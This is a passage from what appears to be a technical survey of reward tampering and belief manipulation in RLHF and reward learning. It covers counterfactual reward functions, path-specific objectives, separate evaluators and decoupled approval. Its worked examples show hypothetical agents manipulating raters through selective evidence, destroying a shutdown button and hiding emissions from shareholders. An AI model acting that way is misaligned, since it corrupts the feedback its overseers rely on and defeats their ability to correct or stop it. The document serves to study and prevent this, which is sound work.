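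The same idea applies to RLHF. If developers fit a preference model once and then freeze it, later changes in the raters' beliefs cannot affect the agent's reward. But the preference model's mistakes also remain, and an agent can learn to exploit them. For example, freezing the scorers in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment would have protected them from changes in the raters' standards, but would not have made them better at spotting invented quotations.

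Correcting the mistakes usually means asking people again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for correcting a flawed, human-specified reward function with new preferences. In a glucose-monitoring test environment, the original function penalises the policies that are best for patients' health because they cost more. The method needed less data than learning a reward function from scratch. It relies on comparisons between the behaviour that the flawed function produces and the behaviour of a reference policy, so the people making them have to look at what the agent has learned to do. If the repaired function then rewards the same agent, the agent can again influence its reward through their beliefs. To prevent this, a designer has to accept the old mistakes or find judges whom the agent has not influenced.

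### Learning what the person wants

Direct learning does without an implemented reward function, at least in principle. The agent's objective is the intended reward function $\theta^*$ itself, which it never observes. It begins with a probability for each candidate function and updates these probabilities as people give it answers, corrections or demonstrations. If $d$ is this data, $s$ the states the agent has seen and $a$ its actions, Bayes' rule gives

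$$P(\theta^* \mid d, s, a) \propto P(\theta^*)\,P(d, s \mid \theta^*, a).$$

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way.

While $\theta^*$ stays fixed, the agent gains nothing by faking the evidence. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it pressures the user into answering "rocks", knowing that a pressured user would say this in either case, it learns nothing from the answer and the probabilities stay at 50%. An honest answer would let it learn which objects are worth collecting. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of information, an agent that knew the source was unreliable would ignore it.

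The weak point is the likelihood, $P(d, s \mid \theta^*, a)$, which describes what people would do or say if they wanted a particular thing. The agent never observes $\theta^*$ or the rewards it implies, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data and the designer has to specify it. A common assumption is that people are more likely to choose an option the better it serves their goals. This need not be true of someone the agent has pressured or misled, and an agent that relied on it might take a pressured answer at face value or dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with an accurate likelihood, the agent still has an incentive to gather information, which Everitt and colleagues note could be harmful if, for example, the agent forcefully interrogated the user.

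Direct learning fails in a more basic way once the agent can change what the person wants. The reward at the next step is now $R(s_{t+1}; \theta^*_{t+1})$, and the agent's action affects $\theta^*_{t+1}$. The path $a_t \to \theta^*_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$ is shorter than the corresponding path for a standard agent, because it doesn't pass through feedback or an updated reward function. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, so an agent that could persuade the user to want rocks instead of diamonds could earn up to two points per step instead of one. Even an agent that always knew exactly what the user wanted would have this incentive, because a persuaded user, unlike a pressured one, really does want rocks.

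"What the person wants" no longer specifies a single objective in this setting. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to such cases by allowing reward functions to evaluate the same event differently. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

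One option is to score the agent by what the person wanted at the beginning, $\theta^*_1$. Persuasion would no longer raise the agent's reward, since the agent cannot change what the person originally wanted. But the agent would have to infer those original wishes partly from answers that people gave after it had influenced them. Doing this reliably requires a model of how the influence changed the answers.

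### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, asked what a learning process must be like if the agent is to have no control over the result. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $\mu$ stand for each environment it might be in. An uninfluenceable process satisfies

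$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history affects what the agent believes about its environment, but it has no separate effect on which reward function is right.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot shift the result of learning on average. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable, and they use a game of chess to show why this may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns its reward if its own side loses. The chance of a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

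The main example is a child choosing a career. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, but the child gets the reward only if the career is the right one, and learns which is right from the first parent they ask. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose which career is right by choosing whom to ask. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals which career is right.

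Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. The agent starts next to the father and two squares from the mother, with money on one side for a banker and a stethoscope on the other for a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent gives the two careers equal weight. They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned if it had walked straight to the mother. The rewards in the table are calculated as if the mother's answer is correct.

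| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: expects 5.2, gets 2.45 on average | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 on average |
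| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 on average | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 on average |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent also knows this and avoids asking, since the answer would lower its reward. The AI chief executive had a similar reason to keep its shareholders from learning about emissions.

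When the parents may disagree, the counterfactual agent does better because the experimenters defined the mother as the authority. The standard agent would have done better if they had chosen the father. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence because it is a mistake whichever parent is the authority.

### Counterfactual reward functions

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general method, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an example. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can then write the function itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function that someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing, because what it writes is not evidence of what that person would have written.

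A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a fixed policy, called the safe policy, and scoring the agent by the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. The agent doesn't have to follow the safe policy. In the version that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent predicts what will happen if it adopts a given plan. It then estimates what the implemented reward function would have been under the safe policy, and uses that function to score the plan's predicted outcome. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

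Unlike a frozen preference model, the counterfactual function can account for changes that the agent did not cause. Suppose a safe recommender would show only cat posts, and the user watches a panda documentary that they would have watched anyway. The documentary raises their chance of clicking a panda link from 40% to 60%. A model frozen before the documentary still values five panda posts at 0.66 clicks. The counterfactual function values them at 1.38, which is more than the 0.97 for cat posts, so the recommender switches to pandas. It still gets no reward for any further enthusiasm that its own posts create.

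The method can also miss a justified change. If shareholders learned about the company's emissions from the AI and would never have found out under the safe policy, the counterfactual function leaves out their new concern.

With a fixed $\theta^*$, the agent can use its evidence to estimate what the user wants and work out what corrections the user would have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer doesn't have to write down a likelihood, provided that the same stable causal mechanisms govern the real and imagined cases and the agent can learn them. Both this method and direct learning can require a lot of computation.

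The calculation is much harder when beliefs can change, because the agent has to predict what people would have come to think after seeing things they never saw. To score the AI chief executive, someone would have to estimate what its shareholders would believe after a year of plain, independently audited reports, even though they spent that year reading the AI's reports. This requires a belief dynamics model, which predicts how a person's beliefs change after a given input. Errors in that model cause errors in the reward. If the model underestimates how much a certain kind of message persuades people, some of the opinions the message produced will be mistaken for ones they would have held anyway.

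### Knowing a safe question without knowing the answer

Defining the safe policy is also difficult, because even asking a question or offering a choice can influence the person who answers. An objection in the 2022 extension of the model to changeable beliefs is that a designer who knew exactly which questions were safe could ask people those questions and build the answers into the agent. The agent would then not need to learn from people in a way that risks belief tampering.

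The experiment with the parents shows that one can know a safe question without knowing its answer. The designers chose the mother as the person to ask, but when all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the agent had to walk over to find out what she would say. A designer could ask her beforehand and write her answer into the reward function, so the objection is right for a single question with a single answer, where the counterfactual method adds nothing to a fixed record of what people said.

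A company's shareholders cannot answer every relevant question in advance, because nobody knows which decisions will come up. But a safe policy can be a procedure, such as giving shareholders an independent auditor's account of each major decision and asking them to vote. The designer could judge this procedure fair without knowing the result of any vote, and the agent could estimate the results of votes that never took place. The procedure doesn't have to run the company well, since it only determines the reward function. Under the counterfactual method, the AI can still talk to shareholders every day, as its job may require, without those conversations setting the standard for its reward.

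The objection is stronger when people can judge the agent's work only by looking at it, as with a summary. Suppose the safe policy shows raters only summaries from an older system. The counterfactual reward function then represents the standards of someone who has never read the new agent's work, but the developers still need that person's verdict on one of the new agent's summaries. They could ask a new rater, but the summary might mislead that rater too. Otherwise they would have to predict the verdict, which could be as hard as judging the summary correctly when the error is subtle.

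Even a good procedure needs precise definitions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that telling an agent to ask a parent requires defining "asking" and "parent", and that designers have to settle much of this in advance. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Letting people correct mistakes in the definitions therefore gives the agent another way to influence the result.

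Everitt and colleagues propose a combination that would keep this freedom. The agent would learn its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but would ignore, when planning, any future change to that process. If the process began to cause problems, people could replace it with one that always returned the reward function then in force. The agent would have no incentive to resist the replacement in order to protect its objective. But it could still gain by influencing the people in charge if their opinions affected its results, as shareholders' and customers' opinions affect a company's profits.

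## Path-specific objectives and the difficulty of dividing beliefs

An agent that cannot gain by influencing its reward function may still gain through other channels, such as people's opinions. A path-specific objective can exclude any channel the designer chooses, whether it runs through the reward function, a customer's opinion or a person's physical position. To apply this to human beliefs, the designer has to decide which beliefs to exclude and estimate the reward the agent would have received without changing them.

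### Ignoring one channel

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. Let $A$ be an AI's action, $C$ the outcome that determines its utility, and $B$ something that also affects $C$ but that the AI should have no reason to manipulate. For example, $C$ could be the reward signal and $B$ the source code of the program that computes it. Taylor's agent evaluates an action as though a separate draw from its own behaviour had already settled $B$:

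$$v_d(d') = E_{A\sim d,\; A'\sim d',\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\,[U(C)].$$

Here $d$ gives the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions, $d'$ is an alternative, and "do" marks a variable as set from outside. The imagined action $A'$ affects the outcome but not $B$, so the agent sees no benefit in rewriting the code. A choice $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher against it.

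Taylor illustrates this with a game about a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If someone presses it, the agent gets more utility from shutting down than from making paperclips. The variable $B$ represents whether the button is pressed.

| Action | Utility if the button counts as unpressed | Utility if the button counts as pressed | Actual utility |
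|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Taylor's agent doesn't, because it treats the state of the button as given. But no single action is optimal for it. If it expects the button to stay unpressed, it prefers to make ten paperclips, which leads people to press the button. If it expects the button to be pressed, it prefers to shut down at once, and then nobody presses it. The solution is to choose between these two actions at random with equal probability. This scores 5 by the formula, but the actual utility is zero whichever action the agent picks. The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but only because it plans using false assumptions about the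 consequences of its actions.

A reply to Taylor's post describes another drawback. Suppose people press a button if and only if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is useful only if people press the button, and a staple only if they don't. If paperclips are worth slightly more, the agent makes one even after seeing tails, because the formula draws the button's state without regard to the coin the agent saw. An agent that ignored its effect on people's opinions in this way would also ignore evidence that those opinions were about to change for other reasons.

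*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* instead makes $B$ artificially independent of the action. This also requires an assumption about which actions $B$ would normally respond to. Any such method must replace the excluded effect with some value, and the choice of value influences what the agent does.

### Delicate and robust state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the approach to sequences of decisions. They divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part, $Z_t$, and a robust part, $S_t$. A delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and their example is a person's political beliefs. The robust part is everything the agent may freely use.

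Designers can find it hard to specify a reward for a state even if they know a lot about it. There may be no acceptable ranking of political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law might forbid rewarding an agent for deliberately moving a market price. The implemented reward function is a special case, because a designer could penalise the agent for changing it, but the changed function might no longer include the penalty. In all these cases, leaving $Z$ out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to control it. The recommender was rewarded only for clicks, but it could still get more clicks by changing the user's opinion of pandas.

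The path-specific objective compares a candidate action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. Apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice, it is

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards and $\varepsilon$ stands for all the chance events. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action.
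2. Work out how the rest of the world would develop if the agent took the candidate action, but with the delicate state following the course from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards.

In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows into the later delicate state from the agent's actions and the robust state. No directed path then runs from the decision through $Z$ to the utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. The arrows out of $Z$ remain, so the agent still takes people's opinions into account when it acts.

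Both steps use the same chance events, which solves the problem with the coin. An agent that has seen heads knows that people would also press the button after the default action. A fixed default also removes the need to randomise, but the agent's picture of the consequences remains inaccurate. If the default in Taylor's game is to shut down at once, the button counts as unpressed and the agent makes ten paperclips. People then press the button, and the actual utility is still zero.

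Designers rarely know exactly what would have happened to the delicate state, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it.

| Estimate | How the designer fills in the delicate state | What it requires | Earlier methods of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how it would develop under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system | Counterfactual reward functions |
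| State baseline | Apply a rule for how it changes from one step to the next | Knowledge of its natural course | None named |
| Fixed state | Keep it at a recorded value | A reliable record, and little natural change | Frozen preference models and current-reward-function optimisation |

The estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated, even indirectly. If it does, the objective includes the excluded path again. Using the system's actual dynamics as the estimate, for example, produces the ordinary objective.

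A path-specific objective does not reward the agent for either changing or preserving a person's preferences. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, discusses a different approach, known as impact measures, which penalise the agent when a person's preferences differ from what they would have been under some safe baseline. An agent penalised for any difference has a reason to stop the person from developing new interests of their own.

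### The ice cream and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in a small game where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way, the ice cream has mostly melted by the time it arrives, and it gets a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path and the agent can't get past. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path by changing the delicate state, the person's position.

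A standard agent barges the person aside and takes the short way, for a return of 10. Under the path-specific objective with a fixed state, the person counts as still standing on the path whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent takes the long way for a return of 1. The lower return is intended, because the reward function leaves out something the designers care about. If it had included a penalty of 11 for barging, the short way would have returned −1 and the long way would still have returned 1.

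In this game, the designers could have added the penalty themselves. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write a suitable penalty, and the game is only an example that makes the calculation easy to follow.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. At its next decision, it treats the river as the person's fixed position, so it deliberately takes the short way. Its average return is 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. They consider this behavior an advantage in many cases, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having tried to cause it.

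The same flexibility is more worrying when the delicate state is a belief. Suppose a chatbot accidentally teaches a rater to mistake confidence for accuracy. The objective doesn't reward the chatbot for changing the rater's standards. But if the designer updates the fixed value to match the new standards before the next decision, the chatbot can get the full reward for exploiting them. Such accidents could be common, because learning by trial and error involves a lot of chance behaviour. The designer could instead keep the rater's original standards throughout, but then the agent would also ignore every legitimate change.

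### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also applied the objective to a simulated recommender system that other researchers built to study how learning systems shift their users' behaviour. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users, and each user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article. Users who click become more loyal, which means they appear more often in later samples. All users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they see.

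Each recommender learns from the clicks it gets, and every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. Without correction, the recommenders gradually encourage the more predictable users to visit more often and develop even more predictable tastes.

The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. They then changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. In the fixed-state version, the score used the users' original preferences. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. For the policy baseline, the researchers simulated how preferences would have changed if the recommender had chosen articles at random.

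Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better. Accuracy was not meaningfully worse. The researchers wanted loyalty to change about as much as before, and it did. None of the versions added more than 15% to training time. Context swapping, an older method that moves recommenders between groups of users, produced less drift at first but more by the end.

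Preferences still drifted somewhat in every version, even with random recommendations, because people in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more drift than random ones because they show a person the same type of article more often. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore didn't stop them from changing, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't really know what desirable behaviour towards preferences would be.

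The experiment shows that the objective can require little computation and have the intended effect when the designer knows how the delicate state works. The researchers had written the rule by which preferences change and could read every user's preferences from a table, so they could replace a preference with its default value just by changing a number. Ward and colleagues later listed testing the method in less artificial environments as future work.

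### Why experiments cannot supply the missing value

A company with millions of users can run experiments instead of relying on such a rule when it faces a single decision with immediate effects. Experiments generally aren't enough when there are several steps, however many people take part.

The reason is a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which Farquhar and colleagues apply to their diagrams. The theorem shows that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable that then influences the utility both along a path that counts and along a path that doesn't. The objective then requires that variable to have two values at once: its value under the candidate action for the path that counts, and its value under the default action for the path that doesn't.

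For example, suppose a company sends a newsletter in two versions, a plain default and a lively alternative. Half the readers open it, whichever version they receive. Everyone who opens it comes to trust the company, and everyone who both opens it and trusts the company clicks a link. The company wants to count clicks without rewarding its newsletter system for changing trust. It randomly assigns the versions and finds that 50% of readers click with either one.

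To score the lively version, the company needs to know how many people would click if they received the lively version but had only the trust that the plain version would have given them. The experiment is consistent with very different answers:

- If the same people open both versions, everyone who opens the lively one would also have gained trust from the plain one. The score is 50%.
- If the people who open the lively version are exactly those who would have ignored the plain one, none of them would have gained any trust. The score is 0%.

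The experimental results are the same in both cases, and would be even if the company could force people to open the newsletter or stop them from opening it. Sending the same person both versions in turn doesn't show which case holds either, because reading one may change how they respond to the other.

In a simulation, the programmer can run the same reader twice with the same random numbers, changing only the version of the newsletter, and see what that reader would do with each version. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a real person, so outside a simulation the company needs an extra assumption. If it assumes that opening one version is unrelated to opening the other, the score is 25%. It would get the same figure by estimating trust from a separate group who received the plain version, whichever of the two cases was true.

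An inaccurate estimate of this kind still removes the incentive. The lively version doesn't affect the people who received the plain one, so the system cannot raise its score by making its own readers more trusting. The error does affect what else the system learns. If the company misjudges how many clicks each version deserves, the system may prefer a worse newsletter. A rough estimate of the default is therefore safer than a rough estimate of the agent's influence, as long as the default is estimated from people the agent has not influenced.

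### Following one belief through the others

The programmers of the recommender simulation represented preferences and loyalty as separate sets of numbers, which gave it a natural division that people's beliefs lack. According to the 2022 version of the principle, a path-specific objective is unlikely to work for most belief tampering, because beliefs seem too tightly coupled to separate into a delicate part and a safe part. That version gives no measurement of the coupling, but a simple calculation shows what it could mean in practice.

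Suppose a rater assesses answers from an AI research assistant, many of which cite the same medical news site. The rater thinks there is a 50% chance the site is reliable. About 90% of a reliable site's claims would be correct, compared with about half of an unreliable site's, and the rater has no other evidence about any particular claim. The assistant then shows the rater independent proof that some of the site's earlier claims were correct. If the rater reasons by Bayes' rule, they will trust the site more and be more confident in its next claim.

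| Earlier claims shown to be correct | Chance that the site is reliable | Chance that its next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% |
| 2 | 76% | 81% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% |

The rater's trust in the site affects what they think of every claim it makes, and each claim they check affects that trust. A sensible person ought to reason this way, so a designer wouldn't want to prevent it. But it lets the assistant increase the rater's trust by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose the assistant found six of the site's earlier claims, of which three were right and three wrong. If the rater saw all six results, they would put the chance that the site is reliable at about 4%. By showing only the three correct claims, the assistant raises this to 85% without making a false statement, and every answer that cites the site becomes more convincing.

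To remove the incentive, the designer might treat trust in the site as delicate and beliefs about particular claims as robust. The objective would then hold trust at 50%, so the rater's belief in the next claim would count as 70% however many successes the assistant showed. This solves the problem if the successes affect belief in the next claim only by raising trust. But another rater might have no general opinion of the site and reason only that it was right the last three times. For this rater, beliefs about earlier claims directly affect belief in the next one. The designer has labelled all of these beliefs as robust, so the assistant would still earn the full reward for showing selective evidence. The two raters could give the same ratings, so the designer couldn't tell from the ratings which kind of rater they had.

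*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes this weakness in general terms. Having no incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy can lead to the same decisions. Here, "the site was right the last three times" is a proxy for "the site is reliable".

The designer could close this gap by treating beliefs about particular claims as delicate too. But then the assistant would get no credit for informing the rater. If it gave a surprising but correct answer and proved it, the objective would use the opinion the rater held before seeing the proof. The more beliefs the designer protects, the closer the reward comes to the judgement of someone who has learned nothing from the assistant's work.

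Even after dividing the beliefs satisfactorily, the designer needs a rating that fits the division. If trust is delicate and the particular claims are not, the objective requires the rating that the rater would give if they knew about the three successes but trusted the site no more than before. By Bayes' rule, nobody with the rater's starting assumptions could hold that combination of beliefs, so the designer can't ask such a person. The designer would have to calculate the rating from a model of how each belief contributes to it. The simulated recommender had such a model, since a click depended on one number in a table. A preference model trained on human comparisons does not provide one, because each comparison records only the rater's overall verdict.

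Farquhar and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a real setting into variables and that beliefs are hard to observe. Their mathematics allows the delicate and robust parts to influence each other, so this coupling doesn't make a path-specific objective impossible in principle. But it increases the number of causal links the designer has to know and creates more proxies through which the incentive can return.

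How serious this problem is depends on the belief. A code reviewer's political views probably have little effect on their opinion of a sorting program, so they would be easy to exclude, but the agent would also gain little by changing them. Trust in a source, or a general standard such as "confident answers are accurate", affects many ratings, which gives the agent more to gain by changing it and makes it harder to separate from other beliefs. A taste for pandas suits the method better, because it can strongly affect clicks while having little to do with the person's other opinions. The method therefore looks more promising for tastes in a recommender system than for factual judgements in RLHF, although researchers would have to measure how raters' beliefs depend on one another to know how large the difference is.

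### Keeping the principle without the division

Dividing beliefs is one way to remove the agent's gain from changing them. A designer could instead stop rewarding the agent for any effect that passes through the person's changed state of mind, whatever that state contains. For instance, once people have read the assistant's answers, the designer could use their later ratings only for other systems.

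This removes several requirements that caused trouble with the news site. The designer doesn't need a list of delicate beliefs or a diagram of how the rater's opinions affect one another. It no longer matters whether three successes work through general trust or directly through a belief about the site's record, because neither route can affect the assistant's later reward. No one has to calculate the rating an imaginary person with some old beliefs and some new ones would give, since the ratings come from real people with all their beliefs intact.

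A related method removes the path by shortening the horizon over which the agent optimizes reward. *MONA* (2025) uses the same graphical test as Farquhar and colleagues to show that its agent has a control incentive on the immediate state and reward but not on later ones. The agent therefore has no incentive to influence beliefs that would increase reward only at a later step, and the designer does not need to identify those beliefs.

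These approaches give up some useful rewards as well as harmful ones. If the assistant teaches a rater to spot a common statistical error, it gets no reward for the resulting improvement in the rater's judgements. A perfect division of beliefs would let the designer reward this improvement while excluding the effects of selective evidence. The designer also has to know whom the agent has influenced. A rater who has never used the assistant may still have heard about the news site from a colleague who has.

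The largest remaining difficulty is influence within a single judgement. An answer can present the three successes, leave out the three failures and then cite the site for its main conclusion. The rater's trust has already risen by the time they score the answer. Discarding that rater's later feedback does not change this score, and discarding the score itself would leave no human judgement of the answer.

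## Keeping influenced people from rewarding the agent that influenced them

Under the 2022 version of the principle, once an agent's output may have changed a person's beliefs, that person's feedback can train a new agent but must not reward the old one. This rule avoids the need to divide beliefs.

### A new agent for each round of feedback

The rule comes from a training procedure that Anthropic had adopted for another reason. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure, called iterated online RLHF, which repeats four steps:

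1. Train the best policy possible against the current preference model.
2. Have crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chat with it and compare its replies.
3. Add their comparisons to the existing ones and fit new preference models.
4. Train new policies against the new preference models.

Anthropic's researchers trained a new model in each round, always starting from the same earlier model, whereas most "online" training keeps updating one model as new data arrives. They wanted to make their preference models more reliable at high scores, where they had too little data. When they trained two policies on equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data included comparisons from the later rounds.

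Suppose agent $A$ writes the replies that people compare in the first round. If $A$ then continues training, its influence on those people can come back to it as reward:

$$a^A \to \theta^*_2 \to \theta^R_2 \to R^A_2.$$

If the developers use the comparisons to train a new agent $B$, the path ends somewhere else:

$$a^A \to \theta^*_2 \to \theta^R_2 \to R^B_2.$$

$A$ can still change what people believe, and those beliefs still shape the next preference model. But the path no longer reaches $A$'s reward, so $A$ has no instrumental control incentive on the beliefs. This assumes that $A$'s objective doesn't include how well $B$ does.

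The rule makes interaction less frequent, because an agent has to finish at least one whole attempt at its task before anyone's feedback can be used, and RLHF needs many attempts. Methods that depend on feedback during the task can't follow the rule. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine might ask whether a report is for specialists or the public. Under the rule, the answer could guide only the machine's successor, so asking would be pointless. Even where the rule can be applied, repeated rounds take time and money. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of RLHF, describes them as effective but expensive and slow.

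### What the new agent inherits

During training, these policies write replies to stored prompts, and the preference model, not a person, scores them. The raters have already finished their work, so the replies can't change their judgements.

The fixed preference model provides this protection by itself, even if the policy isn't new. Starting with a new agent matters only between rounds, and perhaps less than the diagram suggests. A standard RLHF update reinforces the replies that the policy has just written, so if $A$ continued into the second round, the update would not directly credit it for how its first-round replies affected the raters. The new-agent rule mainly guards against agents that plan across rounds and training methods that assign credit across them.

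The new agent also inherits the raters' mistakes. Anthropic's researchers treated the difference between two preference-model scores as a prediction of how often people would prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(Y)-r(X)}}.$$

Suppose that raters at first prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. A preference model fitted to their choices scores the confident answer 0.41 points higher. After several weeks of reading $A$'s fluent replies, the raters prefer the confident answer 80% of the time, and the refitted model scores it 1.39 points higher. $A$ gains nothing from this change, so the developers have followed the rule. But the bonus $B$ gets for confident errors is now more than three times as large, although no one has ever seen its replies.

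These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's crowdworkers made mistakes of this kind. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

The preference models made similar mistakes. In one test, they compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, while the other was polished but wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, the number a candidate needs to win. The models strongly favoured the polished answer. The researchers had written that answer themselves, and they suggested that the models may have failed because they had learned only from machine-written replies. The example therefore doesn't show that the models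 learned this particular error from raters.

Replacing the agent also leaves the same people in place. At one stage of the Anthropic project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers kept working with a select group throughout. They updated the models about once a week for five weeks, so some people probably judged several generations of models. Differences in quality between some older models looked smaller than in earlier work. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but noted that crowdworkers' expectations might have changed after using better models.

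Higher expectations may be good, but the same process could gradually teach raters to favour confidence over accuracy. Each generation of agents could learn the current standard and reinforce it, even if no agent ever gained from its own influence. Developers could recruit new raters for every round, but the old comparisons would still be in the data. The new raters would also have to read the replies they were judging, so a persuasive reply could still earn a higher score by misleading them as they read it.

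### A different person to judge the conversation

A designer can also separate the person who talks to the agent from the person who scores it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) briefly suggests this as a way to penalise manipulative language, since human feedback can do so only if the evaluator isn't also manipulated. The paper reports no experiment.

The arrangement should work better against some kinds of manipulation than others. Kenton and colleagues list tactics such as flattering someone, making them feel guilty and threatening to stop talking to them. These depend on a relationship with the user, and someone who reads the conversation later loses nothing if the agent stops talking. But an invented statistic could mislead both the user and the later reader. In the simulated booking conversations, the later reader would also have believed that the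 user had a ticket, unless they could see the booking tool's error message.

A separate evaluator could also help when the user wanted harmful encouragement from the start, as in the simulated therapy chats, because an evaluator who didn't share that wish could give the reply a low score.

But the evaluator also lacks the user's legitimate knowledge. The user may be the only one who knows whether an explanation cleared up their confusion or whether a repair worked. The developers can ask the user and pass the answer on to the evaluator, but then the user's beliefs affect the reward again. And an evaluator who reads hundreds of conversations with the same agent becomes another person the agent has influenced, so the developers would have to replace evaluators from time to time or use their later scores only for other agents.

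In Anthropic's procedure, the same crowdworkers talked with the model and judged its replies. They chose between two replies at each turn, typically making about four comparisons per conversation. An early reply could therefore affect how someone judged a later one.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval separates what the agent does from what people judge. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose it for agents that can interfere with any feedback they receive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks a supervisor about the second, $q$. The supervisor's score for $q$ is supposed to take account of its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to maximise that immediate score. If $w$ stands for the policy's adjustable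 parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of each adjustment, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(q\mid s).$$

This makes $q$ more likely in proportion to $\tilde d$, the score the agent receives. Suppose that score is the supervisor's true approval, $\delta(s,q)$, plus a corruption $c(a)$ caused by the action the agent carried out. Because the agent draws $a$ and $q$ independently, the expected effect of the corruption is a product:

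$$E[c(a)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(q\mid s)] = E[c(a)]\;E[\nabla_w\log\pi_w(q\mid s)].$$

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1:

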